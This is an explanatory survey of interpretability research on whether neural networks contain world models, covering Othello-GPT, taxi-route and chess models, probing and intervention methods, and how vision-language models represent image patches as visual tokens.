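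Li and colleagues describe a neural network as a function from inputs $X$ to outputs $Y$, where the inputs come from a world $W$ through an observation function $\alpha$. They split the network at one layer into a first part $f_1$, which turns the input into activations $Z$, and a second part $f_2$, which turns the activations into the output. Their opening example is a network that steers a robot vacuum cleaner. The table applies the same terms to Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello.

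| | Robot vacuum cleaner | Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| World $W$ | a living room | a game of Othello |
| Observation $\alpha$ | a camera | writing down the moves |
| Input $X$ | camera images | the list of moves so far |
| Activations $Z$ | numbers in a middle layer | numbers in a middle layer |
| Model $M$ | the robot's place on a floor plan | the state of each of the 64 squares |
| Output $Y$ | signals to the motors | scores for the next move |

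The activations contain a world model if there are two simple functions, $\varphi_1$ from the world to $M$ and $g$ from the activations to $M$, such that for every state $w$ of the world

$$g\big(f_1(\alpha(w))\big) = \varphi_1(w)$$

The right side takes the robot's position directly from the living room. The left side starts with the camera image, runs the first part of the network and reads the position from the activations. The two results only have to agree approximately, since real networks are rarely exact.

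Without the word "simple", the definition would be trivial. If $g$ could be any function, it could compute the variable itself, and a network would contain a model of anything its activations carry information about. Researchers therefore decide beforehand which functions to allow, and they usually require $g$ to be linear, which makes it a linear probe. Simplicity is harder to define for $\varphi_1$, because nobody can write a formula for something like a living room. Li and colleagues suggest allowing functions that a person can describe, or that human labellers can quickly compute.

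The definition covers only the current state of the world, so a network can satisfy it without being able to simulate the result of an action. But a network doesn't satisfy it just by performing well. Li and colleagues would not say that a program has a model of tic-tac-toe if it looks up every position in a table, much as the second chess program copied recorded games.

### Three tests

A world model in this sense can still be uninteresting, so Li and colleagues add three tests.

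A world model is *learned* if no simple function $h$ of the input $x$ satisfies $h(x) = g(f_1(x))$, where $f_1(x)$ is the network's activations and $g$ is the probe. A network's model of geography would fail this test if its inputs were co-occurrence vectors. Li and colleagues leave open whether the maps in Llama 2 are learned. They also suggest replacing $f_1$ with a random function and checking whether the probe then fails, because inputs and activations can differ greatly in size.

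A world model is *emergent* if no simple function could read it from the network's output. A network trained to rate the mood of reviews outputs the mood, so finding mood represented inside it is unsurprising and does not count as emergent. "Emergent" here does not mean that something appears suddenly during training.

The third test is whether the world model is *causal*. It asks whether some aspect $A$ of the output depends on $M$ in a predictable way:

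$$h\big(f_2(z)\big) = \varphi_2\big(g(z)\big)$$

Here $h$ extracts the aspect from the output, and $\varphi_2$ predicts it from the model. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a network that Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the writer was pleased. The network wrote negative text when the researchers fixed that neuron at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one. The neuron affects the mood of the text but doesn't determine the next character.

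Testing whether a network uses a variable requires intervening on it. Suppose a network steers a robot, and half of its activations contain an accurate floor plan of the room, but the later layers take input only from the other half. A probe would find the floor plan, and on ordinary inputs the plan would correlate with the robot's movements, since both depend on the same room. To show that the plan has no effect, a researcher would have to change it and see that the robot moves as before.

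The simplest intervention adds a vector to the activation while the network is running:

$$z' = z + s\,v$$

The vector $v$ is the direction that represents some property, and $s$ sets the size of the change. Researchers can also subtract the property's current value first, remove a direction, or copy activations from another input. They need to predict each effect beforehand. They should also try changes of the same size in random directions, because any large disturbance can alter the output.

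Li and colleagues call $M$ causally complete if it determines the whole output. They think researchers are unlikely to find a complete world model in ChatGPT. They speculate that the most anyone can hope to find in a general-purpose system is a *local* world model, which works only for some kinds of input.

### The board in Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A new disc must enclose one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The enclosed discs then change colour.

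Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on lists of moves such as "E3, D3, C4". Each square was one token, and the model received no rules, board or information about which squares are neighbours. *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, the first author's account in The Gradient, reports that the trained model's predicted next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained one.

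The first three moves show why this is hard. The game begins with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Black plays E3, which encloses E4 and turns it black. White plays D3, which encloses D4 and turns it white. Black plays C4, which turns D4 black again. D4 has changed colour twice, although it doesn't appear in the text "E3, D3, C4". White can now play B3, B5, F3 or F5.

The researchers looked for a representation of the board by training 64 probes, one per square, to classify the square as black, white or empty. Each probe was a small two-layer neural network. Their error rate was 1.7 per cent on the trained model and 26.2 per cent on the untrained one, which serves as the random function that Li and colleagues recommend for the first test. The probes get almost three quarters of the squares right even on the untrained model, because its activations still contain some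 information about the moves.

Whether the board is learned depends on the part in question. Discs never leave the board, so a square is occupied if it held a disc at the start or its name is in the move list. A linear function of the list can compute this, so "empty" fails the test. Colour is different because any later move may flip a disc. To compute the colour of D4, a network has to determine which lines each move enclosed, which depends on the colours of other discs at the time.

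The colours also pass the second test. The output indicates which moves are legal, and this depends on the colours but doesn't reveal all of them. On a crowded board, some discs could change colour without changing which moves are legal.

### Mine and yours

A flexible probe can do part of the calculation itself, so the two-layer probes' success left doubt about whether the model represents the board. Linear probes did poorly in *Emergent World Representations*. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that this was because Othello-GPT encodes a disc by whether it belongs to the player whose turn it is, not by whether it is black or white. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes could read the board.

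A little arithmetic shows why the labels matter so much. Let $m$ be 1 for my disc and −1 for yours, and let $p$ be 1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's. If $c$ is 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, then

$$c = m \cdot p$$

No weighted sum of $m$ and $p$ equals their product in all four cases, so a linear probe can't compute the product, but a two-layer probe can. The first probes had therefore found real information about the board, but they were trained to output it in a form the model doesn't use. The code also suits the model's task, because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players once the discs are "mine" and "yours". *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports a more general speculation from the earlier work that models often represent world knowledge linearly because matrix multiplication can easily pick out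 different linear features for each neuron.

### Changing a disc

The position after "E3, D3, C4" also shows how an intervention on the board works. Suppose a researcher edits the activations so that they represent D5 as black instead of white, but leaves the list of moves unchanged. On the edited board, white can no longer play B3, because it needs a white disc on D5 to enclose C4. White can now play D6, which would enclose D5 and D4 between D6 and D3. B5, F3 and F5 stay legal. The edit should make B3 unlikely and D6 likely if the model uses its board, but leave its predictions unchanged if it only matches patterns in the move list.

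The researchers made edits of this kind and compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. According to The Gradient, the average error was 0.12 squares. The error was equally low for boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, such as boards with two separate groups of discs. This is stronger evidence than success on ordinary positions, because no game in the training data could have led to such a board.

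The researchers used the same technique to find which discs matter for a move. They flipped each disc in turn and recorded how much the probability of a given next move changed. The discs with large effects were the ones that make the move legal, namely the player's own disc at the far end of a line and the opponent's discs in between. *Emergent World Representations* is more cautious than the later account and claims only that the board can be used to control the network "in certain situations".

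Nanda and colleagues controlled the model accurately by simply adding or subtracting the directions for "mine" and "yours". This effect is harder to attribute to the probe, because adding a fixed vector involves no calculation about Othello.

In small models, the causal test can fail even when the probe works. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained Othello models of several sizes. A model with one layer and one attention head made legal moves about 95 per cent of the time, and the larger ones over 99 per cent. Linear probes recovered the board about as well from the one-layer model as from the first layer of the larger ones. But changing the board representation in the one-layer model did not change its moves as it should have, so the model evidently computed them in some other way. A model with four layers and one head behaved much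 like the full-sized one.

### Programs and spatial relations

Othello-GPT is unusual because the researchers knew every rule of the game it was trained on. Two other studies apply similar methods to systems closer to ordinary language models, but neither settles all three tests.

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a language model on example inputs and outputs, followed by a program that turns one into the other. They then used probes to look in the model's activations for information about what the programs do when they run. In the second half of training, the probes' accuracy was strongly and linearly related to how often the model wrote correct programs for new examples. The activations also contained information about the effects of instructions the model had not yet written.

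A probe might work out the effects of the instructions so far by itself. Jin and Rinard designed what they call semantic probing interventions to rule this out. If the probe can run programs by itself, it should learn the effects equally well when instructions are given invented meanings, such as "left" meaning right. If the model has already computed the effects, the probe should do better with the real meanings. Despite their name, these interventions test whether the model has learned the information, and they don't show that its next instruction depends on the state it represents. The link between readable meaning and correct programs suggests that it does, but both could improve simply because training continues.

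In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave a Llama 3.2 model sentences such as "The cup is above the table", built from 61 objects and six relations. Linear probes identified the relations from the model's activations almost perfectly. After the researchers reduced the activations to a few dimensions, the direction for "above and right" was close to the sum of the directions for "above" and "right". For the four such combinations in a plane, the angle between the sum and the actual direction averaged 6 degrees. In the full space it averaged 67 degrees, so this additive pattern describes only a small part of the activations.

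To test whether the vectors for spatial relations affect the model's answers, Tehenan and colleagues added one just before the model gave an object's location. The answer matched the added relation in 446 of 600 trials. The success rate was 100 per cent for "above", "below" and "left", 79 per cent for "right", 62 per cent for "in front" and 5 per cent for "behind". They suspect that "in front of" is harder because it consists of several tokens, but this doesn't explain the failure with "behind", which is a single word.

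The study's larger problem is with the first two tests. The word "above" is in the prompt and is also the answer the researchers count as a success, so a simple function of either the input or the output can identify the relation. Adding the vector might move an object in an internal space, or it might just make the word "above" more likely. A stronger version would state that the cup is above the table and the table is above the rug, then ask where the cup is relative to the rug. The model would have to combine the positions, and a researcher could predict how moving the table should change the answer.

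### Taxi routes in Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) use a behavioural definition, under which a model recovers a world if it can produce exactly the sequences that are valid in it. They show that legal next moves are weak evidence of this. In their example, players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks a column at random uses no information about the board, but its move is legal in more than 99 per cent of positions because columns are rarely full.

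They propose two better tests. The compression test checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state, and the distinction test checks whether it allows different continuations after two sequences that lead to different states.

Their main experiment used taxi rides in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each ride consisted of a starting point and a destination, followed by turns such as "N" and "NW". One model learned from 2.9 million shortest routes, another from 31 million routes that were shortest under randomly altered street lengths, and a third from 91 million random walks. The table gives percentages. The last two columns show what share of rides stayed valid when the researchers randomly replaced 1 or 75 per cent of the model's turns with other legal ones.

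| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) | 1% detours | 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100 | 91 | 10 | 20 | 69 | 0 |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 100 | 92 | 5 | 24 | 52 | 0 |
| Random walks | 100 | 99 | 50 | 100 | 99 | 74 |

When there were no detours, at least 96 per cent of every model's rides were valid. Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a street map from the random-walk model's routes, and it contained streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. Random transcription errors at the same rate as the model's errors damaged the true map much less. They concluded that the models were very far from recovering the street map.

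They ran the same tests on two Othello models from the earlier research. The one trained on random games did well on compression and distinction, and played nearly perfectly after detours. The one trained on championship games did poorly on compression and distinction, and failed immediately after detours. The two had looked similar when judged by probes and by whether their moves were legal. Training on skilled play may be a worse way to learn the rules, since a move can be missing from the data either because it is illegal or because it is bad.

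Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, re-examined the taxi models and reached a different conclusion about the one trained on random walks. They represented each intersection by the average activation of rides passing through it, minus the overall average. In layer 18 of 48, comparing an activation with these averages identified the correct intersection at least 90 per cent of the time for 99.6 per cent of intersections. The activations also encoded information about the streets. For intersections left out of the training data, a linear probe identified the next intersection after a legal turn 89.2 per cent of the time.

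To test whether the model's representation of the taxi's location affected its moves, Beckmann and colleagues chose two intersections that were each one move from the destination but required different moves. With the taxi at one, they subtracted that intersection's vector and added the other's. In 93 per cent of 200 trials, the model chose the move that was right for the other intersection. It never did so without the edit, and did so in 8 per cent of trials when the vectors belonged to random intersections. The model also represented the direction of the destination. When the researchers removed this information, the model's moves stayed legal but it rarely reached distant destinations.

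If the model has a good map, its strange routes must have another cause, which Beckmann and colleagues think is crowding. The vectors for more than 4,500 intersections share a small part of the activation space, with 90 per cent of their variation in 244 dimensions. When the signal for the taxi's actual location is weak, the vector for another intersection can dominate, and the model then picks a turn that is legal at that other intersection. This happens most on long rides that are still far from their destination, which are very rare in the training data. Most mix-ups still produce a legal turn, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar vectors.

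This account also explains part of the poor compression score. The researchers examined 146 pairs of routes leading to the same place. They could correctly read the shared intersection from the activations for both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the compression test. Adding the correct intersection's vector after every move raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69 and the share of legal rides in another test from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. A perfect compression score is 1, so much of the failure remains.

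The original criticism holds up better for the other two models. Beckmann and colleagues, using the same method, could reliably identify only 12.7 per cent of the intersections in the model trained on shortest routes and 17.1 per cent in the one trained with altered street lengths. These models seem to represent the direction of the destination but have only a poor map. Both papers can be right about the random-walk model, because Vafa and colleagues measured which routes it allows, while Beckmann and colleagues measured what its activations contain and affect.

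### Orbits without gravity

A model can also represent the state of its world without representing the law that governs it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on the paths of planets and asked whether it had learned Newton's mechanics. In Newton's account, the force between two bodies with masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at distance $r$ is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

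The transformer predicted the paths accurately. The researchers then trained it further to output the force on the planet at each point, using a small set of examples. They reasoned that many possible laws fit a small set, so how a model generalises from it reveals what the model has already learned. A model that already worked with forces should need only a few examples to get the rest right. But when they searched for a formula that fitted the predicted forces, they got one that made no physical sense.

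*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) illustrates the difference with a historical example. Kepler described the shapes of planetary orbits and could predict where a planet would be, but Newton explained why planets move as they do. The paper reports that the force was missing even with 20 billion tokens of training data, and that the reason is unclear.

In Li and colleagues' terms, the experiment is evidence against one choice of $M$, the force on the planet. The activations could still contain the planet's position, its speed or the shape of its ellipse, any of which could support accurate predictions. The result matters most to people who hope to discover new laws inside a network, because a network may predict accurately without containing the law. Because the experiment relies on further training, which changes the weights, it measures what the model learns easily rather than what its activations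 contained beforehand.

### Chess against an adversary

Random detours may miss a model's worst mistakes, so in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) had an opponent search for them. They trained 24 chess models, each with 86 million weights, using six collections of games and four training methods. On test games, the models trained on the largest collections predicted legal moves between 99.75 and 99.98 per cent of the time.

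In the attack, the model plays black against an opponent that always chooses the legal white move after which the model gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. The attack succeeds if the model ever makes an illegal move. Balogh and Jelasity started each game from one of 1,000 openings in the training data. Against a standard next-token model trained on 10 million random games, the attack succeeded 97.2 per cent of the time. The same model made an illegal move 67.3 per cent of the time when white moved at random, and 17.2 per cent when the model chose white's moves as well.

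These error rates are per game, so they look worse than rates per move. A model that plays an illegal move 0.25 per cent of the time makes at least one in about 16 per cent of 70-move games, even without an opponent who looks for weaknesses. Still, the attack shows that illegal moves are likely in some positions, and that an opponent can steer the model into them.

The models trained on 16 million human games seemed much sounder, as the attack succeeded in only about 39 per cent of games against the standard version. But its success rate rose to 86.4 per cent when games began with 30 random moves by each player. Human games usually stay within familiar kinds of position, and the model apparently had not learned the rules well enough to apply them in unfamiliar ones.

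Balogh and Jelasity also tested whether the models use the board that a linear probe can read from their activations. In one attack, white chose moves that made the probe's board as wrong as possible. This led the model trained on 10 million random games to make an illegal move 54.1 per cent of the time, less often than when white moved at random. Only 14.4 per cent of these illegal moves were legal on the probe's board. In the other cases, the model played an illegal move even though its activations contained enough information to rule it out. The researchers also found that the changes to the activation that would improve the board reading were almost perpendicular to those that would improve the next move. They conclude that the board has little or no causal role in most of the models.

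That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the probes read the last layer. The only step left after that layer is the comparison with the vocabulary, so a model could have already finished using the board in its middle layers. Beckmann and colleagues made their successful edits in layer 11 of 48. A fairer causal test would change the representation of the board in each layer of the chess models and check the resulting moves. Even so, the illegal moves show that the models don't apply the rules of chess reliably.

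### A board and a bag of rules

Othello-GPT uses an internal representation of the board, but it also seems to rely on many narrow rules. Nanda and colleagues found hints of several separate mechanisms for predicting legal moves near the end of the game. Balogh and Jelasity cite *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 analysis, as evidence that Othello-GPT's world model is fragmented. Li and colleagues write that the model uses a variety of brittle heuristics despite its internal board.

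The two findings are compatible because representing the board and finding the legal moves are separate tasks. For example, a player may use D6 if D5 is the opponent's and D4 is the player's own, or if D5 and D4 are both the opponent's and D3 is the player's own. Further conditions cover longer lines and other directions. A person can state all of them in one sentence, but a network could learn them as separate rules, starting with the most common. Each rule would use the represented board correctly, and changing a disc in that representation would have the predicted effect wherever a rule applied. The network would fail only on rare lines for which it had learned no rule.

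A network can also use heuristics that don't depend on its representation of the board. Late in a game, when few squares are empty, it might do quite well by favouring certain squares without checking any lines. Its final scores could then be the sum of a contribution from the board representation and one from the shortcut. The two mostly agree in ordinary games, so errors are rare, but they disagree on unusual positions or after an intervention. Li and colleagues allow for this mixture by treating equations that hold only approximately as evidence for a world model that partly explains the network's behaviour.

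A world model may even develop from cruder heuristics. Beckmann and colleagues tracked a smaller taxi model during training. The model learned which turns were legal and roughly where the destination lay before it could reliably tell individual intersections apart. They suggest that it first grouped intersections by their legal turns and then separated them within each group. If so, it makes little sense to ask when the model stopped using heuristics and acquired a map.

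### Can a flexible map find anything?

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that a successful intervention in the causal test may reveal more about the function that connects the network to the proposed model than about the network itself. They study causal abstraction, a method that treats a network as carrying out an algorithm if interventions on the two have matching effects.

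One of their tasks is to complete sentences like "Ann and Ben found a mango. Ben gave it to". The right answer is "Ann", the person who isn't giving. A simple algorithm for this needs one variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. To look for the variable in a network, researchers train an invertible function $a$, the alignment map, that rearranges the activation so that certain coordinates contain it. They run two sentences, swap those coordinates and undo the rearrangement:

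$$z' = a^{-1}\big(\text{swap}(a(z_1),\, a(z_2))\big)$$

Here $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the activations for the two sentences. The network then finishes its calculation from $z'$. If its answer matches the algorithm's answer after the same swap, the intervention counts as a success.

Most researchers restrict the alignment map $a$ to linear functions. Sutter and colleagues prove that without this restriction, any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that solves it, under a few further assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs always produce different activations and that, in every layer, some activation leads to each possible output. Because of the first assumption, the activation still identifies the whole input. A sufficiently complex map can therefore work out what the input was, calculate the algorithm's variable even if the network never does, and choose an activation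 that gives the desired answer.

They also found such maps in practice. Using neural networks as alignment maps, they reached a perfect success rate on the sentence task with language models whose weights were still random. The method also matched the algorithm to small trained models that cannot do the task. These networks can't be using the algorithm, so the successful interventions are misleading.

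One reply is to insist on simple maps, as Li and colleagues do. The results of Sutter and colleagues support this, because linear maps came close to perfect success only for the fully trained model, and their success rate rose during training roughly along with the model's ability. A linear test can therefore distinguish a network that has learned the task from one that hasn't. But it will miss variables that a network represents nonlinearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that report such variables. They see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. In the case of Othello-GPT, researchers who insisted on linear probes and looked for black and white discs would have concluded that the network did not represent the board, while those who accepted any probe could have found a board almost anywhere.

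Another reply appeals to generalisation. Sutter and colleagues concede that their theorem only proves that a map exists, and they describe such a map as an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn the map from limited data or that it works on new inputs. However, they measured their success rates on examples they had not used to train the maps, which weakens this reply. A convincing test has to use inputs that differ more from the training examples, as the test with impossible Othello boards did.

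Researchers can also avoid fitting the map to the outcome. Beckmann and colleagues got their vectors by averaging activations, without using the effects of any intervention, so the vectors were not tuned to produce the correct turn. Vectors for random intersections rarely produced it. The procedure also doesn't find a map in every network. In the model trained on shortest routes, moving the taxi worked in more than half of the trials for only 14.9 per cent of intersections, compared with 94 per cent in the random-walk model.

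## How images enter a language model and what happens to them inside

The networks discussed so far received text or lists of moves, split into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Many language models now also answer questions about photographs, which contain no such tokens. Most of these vision-language models process the picture in the same layers as the text, so researchers can use them to test whether layers trained on text can work with something other than words.

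### From pixels to visual tokens

LLaVA-1.5-7B is an openly available vision-language model built on a version of Llama-2-7B. Its software resizes a photograph to 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into 576 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, arranged in 24 rows of 24.

An image encoder then turns each patch into a vector. LLaVA uses the encoder from CLIP, a system that OpenAI trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. Each patch can attend to every other patch inside the encoder, so the vector for a patch of crust can already contain information about the plate and the fork.

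A small network called the projector maps each of these vectors to the length that the language model uses. It usually has one to three layers and works on each patch separately. Its outputs, called visual tokens, enter the same sequence as the text embeddings. If $v_i$ is the encoder's vector for patch $i$ and $e_1, \dots, e_m$ are the text embeddings, then

$$p_i = \text{proj}(v_i), \qquad \text{input} = [\,p_1, \dots, p_n,\; e_1, \dots, e_m\,]$$

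A visual token is a vector that is not an entry in any vocabulary, and like the running vector between two layers, it need not match any row of the embedding table.

The layers treat all the vectors in the sequence alike. If the text is "What is on the plate?", attention heads at those words can take in information from every patch, because the patches come first. Each patch can receive information only from patches before it, so inside the language model the top of the picture cannot receive information from the bottom. This restriction makes little sense for a picture, and Kim, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) removed it in *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* as one of three changes that together improved their models on a wide range of tests.

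Training uses pictures with captions, and the loss counts only the caption's tokens $y_t$:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_t \log P\big(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, \text{image}\big)$$

No term in this loss asks the model to predict a patch.

### Training only the projector

LLaVA's training has two stages. In the first, developers train the projector and keep the encoder and the language model frozen. In the second, they train the language model too. Krojer and colleagues stopped after the first stage to see what the projector could do alone. They trained a projector for each of the nine pairings of three language models (OLMo-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama3-8B) with three image encoders. Each run took 12,000 steps, with eight examples per step.

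The resulting models wrote reasonable captions. An automated judge gave them an average of 6.0 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 8.5 for Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, an off-the-shelf vision-language model.

Every weight in the frozen layers came from training on text. If describing a photograph required operations that training on text doesn't produce, the projector could not have supplied them, because it handles one patch at a time. This result is cleaner than the one Lu and colleagues got with a frozen GPT-2, because the language model here keeps its original output layer and needs no internal changes.

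When a trained projector connects an image encoder to a frozen language model, the encoder has already done most of the visual work, and the projector only has to find vectors to which the frozen layers respond usefully. Success therefore doesn't show that text-trained layers can analyse raw images. Language could also have entered through two of the three encoders, CLIP and SigLIP, which learned from captions. The third, DINOv2, learned from images alone. It worked too, but its captions scored 4.4 on average, against 6.8 for the other two. Its projector still learned from captions, so no encoder was connected without language data. One possible reason the projector works is that separately trained image and text models arrange their data in partly similar ways.

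### Other ways in

Some designs keep the image out of the text sequence and deliver it to later layers instead. One of them, gated cross-attention, inserts an extra attention block between the layers of the language model. If $h$ holds the text vectors and $Z$ the projected image vectors, the block computes

$$h' = h + \tanh(\alpha)\,\text{CrossAttention}(h, Z)$$

The queries come from the text, and the keys and values from the image. The number $\alpha$ starts at zero, so at the beginning of training the language model works as it did before. A simpler variant adds the image vectors to the keys and values of the language model's existing attention. In both designs, each layer gets its own projection of the encoder's output. The language model never updates the image vectors or passes information between them.

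*The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (Suharitdamrong, Alex and colleagues, 2026) compared these designs with the same training data and settings, using language models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. Placing the image in the input sequence gave the best results overall. The simpler variant came close, while gated cross-attention was far behind. The gaps were widest for reading text in images and for video, which require a model to combine many patches or frames. The input-sequence design also used more computation in training, which may explain part of its lead.

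A picture can also become a sequence of discrete tokens. An image tokenizer matches each region of the picture to an entry in a fixed list of codes, and each code gets its own row in the embedding table, as a word piece does. If the codes are also in the output vocabulary, the model can produce a picture by predicting one code after another, and a separate decoder turns the codes into pixels. Meta's Chameleon works like this. Transfusion predicts text tokens but produces pictures by diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step.

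Training a model to output pictures changes what it must learn to lower its loss. A caption for the pie may not mention the pattern of the crust, but a model needs to represent that pattern to draw the pie. The studies below examined models that output only text, so their results may not hold for models that also produce images.

### Reading visual tokens with a lens

Probing the visual tokens would require labelled examples of every property being studied. A lens needs no labelled examples, because it compares an activation with a set of reference vectors and returns the words that the most similar vectors belong to.

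To interpret a model's activations, researchers have mostly compared them with one of two sets of reference vectors. EmbeddingLens uses the rows of the embedding table. LogitLens uses the rows of the unembedding matrix, so it shows what the model would predict next if the current layer were its last. Both methods return single tokens, which are often just fragments of words, and both use the same reference vectors at every layer, although the model's activations change from layer to layer.

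Krojer and colleagues built a third lens, LatentLens, from words in context. They ran 2.99 million short descriptions from Visual Genome through each language model and stored the words' activation vectors at eight depths. For a patch showing part of a church tower, the nearest stored vector might be the one for "clocks" in a phrase about a large tower. The lens can match a visual token at one depth with a word at another.

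To evaluate the lenses, the researchers showed GPT-5 a picture with one patch marked and had it judge the five words that each lens returned. A visual token counted as interpretable if at least one word was related to the picture, whether it named something in the patch, named something elsewhere in the picture or described a related idea. GPT-5 agreed with the researchers' own ratings on 84 per cent of 1,020 examples. The table gives averages over all layers and 15 models (the nine pairs and six off-the-shelf models).

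| Lens | Reference vectors | Interpretable visual tokens |
|---|---|---|
| EmbeddingLens | embedding table | 32% |
| LogitLens | unembedding matrix | 24% |
| LatentLens | words in context, at eight depths | 68% |

In the nine pairs, LatentLens usually gave 60 to 85 per cent at every layer, including the input. The off-the-shelf models varied more, from 86 per cent for Molmo-7B-D to about a third for two models with more than 30 billion weights.

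The criterion is generous, and LatentLens has an advantage because it draws its words from descriptions of photographs. A random word from those descriptions is more likely to fit a photograph than one from a vocabulary full of word fragments and bits of computer code, which could explain part of the gap between the lenses. Some matches are too specific for that explanation. When a picture contained written words, LatentLens returned the same words for the patches that showed them, at least with the CLIP encoder. With DINOv2, it returned generic words such as "screenshot".

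The visual tokens at the input were usually most similar to text representations from the middle of the network. With OLMo and SigLIP, most of their nearest neighbours came from layer 8. With Qwen2 and SigLIP, the nearest neighbours came from layer 16 regardless of the visual token's layer. By the middle layers, a language model has combined each word with its context, so the projector evidently maps an image patch to something like a word already interpreted in context, rather than to an entry in the embedding table.

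### Visual tokens that carry little

Some visual tokens contain no information about the picture. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, grouped the tokens entering LLaVA-1.5-7B by similarity and found that about 40 per cent were almost the same for every image. They divided these into "sink" tokens, which resemble tokens known to attract attention without contributing content, and "dead" tokens, which attract little attention. The rest, which they call "alive", differ from image to image.

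The effects of removing tokens support this division. Removing the dead tokens, about 30 per cent of the total, raised the model's average score on a set of tests from 52.7 to 53.7. Removing the same number at random from the rest lowered the score to 50.1. Removing the sink tokens made no difference.

A single alive token can hold several facts at once. Fan and colleagues drew small pictures in which an object or a few letters fitted exactly into one patch. The model recognised six of the objects, and for five of those it also gave the right colour and number. It could read "Jack" and "Fu" in a single patch but often failed on "tT" and "gb", which the text tokenizer splits in two. How the tokenizer splits text therefore seems to affect what the model can report about an image. The model also tended to give the colour of the background instead of the object's, so it can mix up details within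 a patch.

### What the layers do to them

Visual tokens change little in the first layers of a language model, possibly in part because their vectors are long. Each layer adds an update to a token's vector. An update of length 1 at right angles turns a vector of length 1 by 45 degrees, but a vector of length 100 by only about half a degree. Fan and colleagues found that the vectors for visual tokens are much longer than those for text. When they shrank the visual vectors to a hundredth of their length, the early layers changed them about as much as they change text, but the model understood images less well. Letting the visual tokens skip the first few layers slightly improved the average score. This fits Krojer and colleagues' finding that visual tokens resemble text vectors from the middle of the network.

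Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026), in *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, followed visual tokens through the layers of models with 3 to 72 billion weights. One of their measures is the effective number of directions that a set of vectors uses,

$$r = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the share of the vectors' total squared length along direction $i$. If 50 directions have equal shares, $r$ is 50. If one direction has nearly everything, $r$ is close to 1. For visual tokens this number settled after a few layers, as did two other measures. For text it kept changing.

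They then replaced the visual tokens at one layer with those from an earlier layer. The captions kept nearly the same meaning, even when the layers were far apart. Replacing text vectors in the same way changed the captions more as the distance between layers grew.

Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, report a similar contrast in a small study of PaliGemma-3B. They copied activations from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17 of the model's 18. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and changed output probabilities (zero if they are identical) was 0.20 for visual tokens and 34.23 for text. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the text positions include the last one, from which the model computes its output, and because hardly any layers are left after the change to take in information from the image. Ghosh and colleagues exchanged tokens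 at many depths, which makes their result more informative.

Visual tokens can change little from layer to layer and still be needed. When Ghosh and colleagues deleted all visual tokens after a given layer, captions became much worse if the deletion came early, and were close to normal only if the tokens remained until late in the network. Single-token answers suffered less. A plausible reason is that a caption needs new information from the image for each word, while a multiple-choice answer needs it only once. If so, later layers keep using the visual tokens even though the tokens barely change.

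### Why the studies disagree

Kim and colleagues reached a different view of the input by comparing visual tokens entering a LLaVA model with the embedding table. The closest entries were unrelated strings such as "_status", with cosine similarities of only about 0.1. At the output, the closest words often matched the image patch, such as "tail" and "belly" for parts of a cat. They concluded that the language model gradually translates visual tokens into text.

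The studies of the input differ in what they compared the visual tokens with and in what they counted as a match.

| Study | Compared with | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | embedding table | researchers' inspection | mostly unrelated strings |
| Fan and colleagues | embedding table | label of the object among the top five | 2% of tokens on an object |
| Krojer and colleagues, EmbeddingLens | embedding table | any related word among the top five | under 20% for Qwen2, 34–62% for OLMo |
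| Krojer and colleagues, LatentLens | words in context | any related word among the top five | about 60–85% |

This resolves most of the conflict. Kim and colleagues used Qwen2.5, and a related model, Qwen2, also gave the lowest results with EmbeddingLens in the other study. Visual tokens can resemble words in context even when they are unlike the embedding table. Krojer and colleagues also cite support for early similarity from a different method, in which researchers adjusted images until their activations matched those of a text. This produced recognisable content from the first layer onwards.

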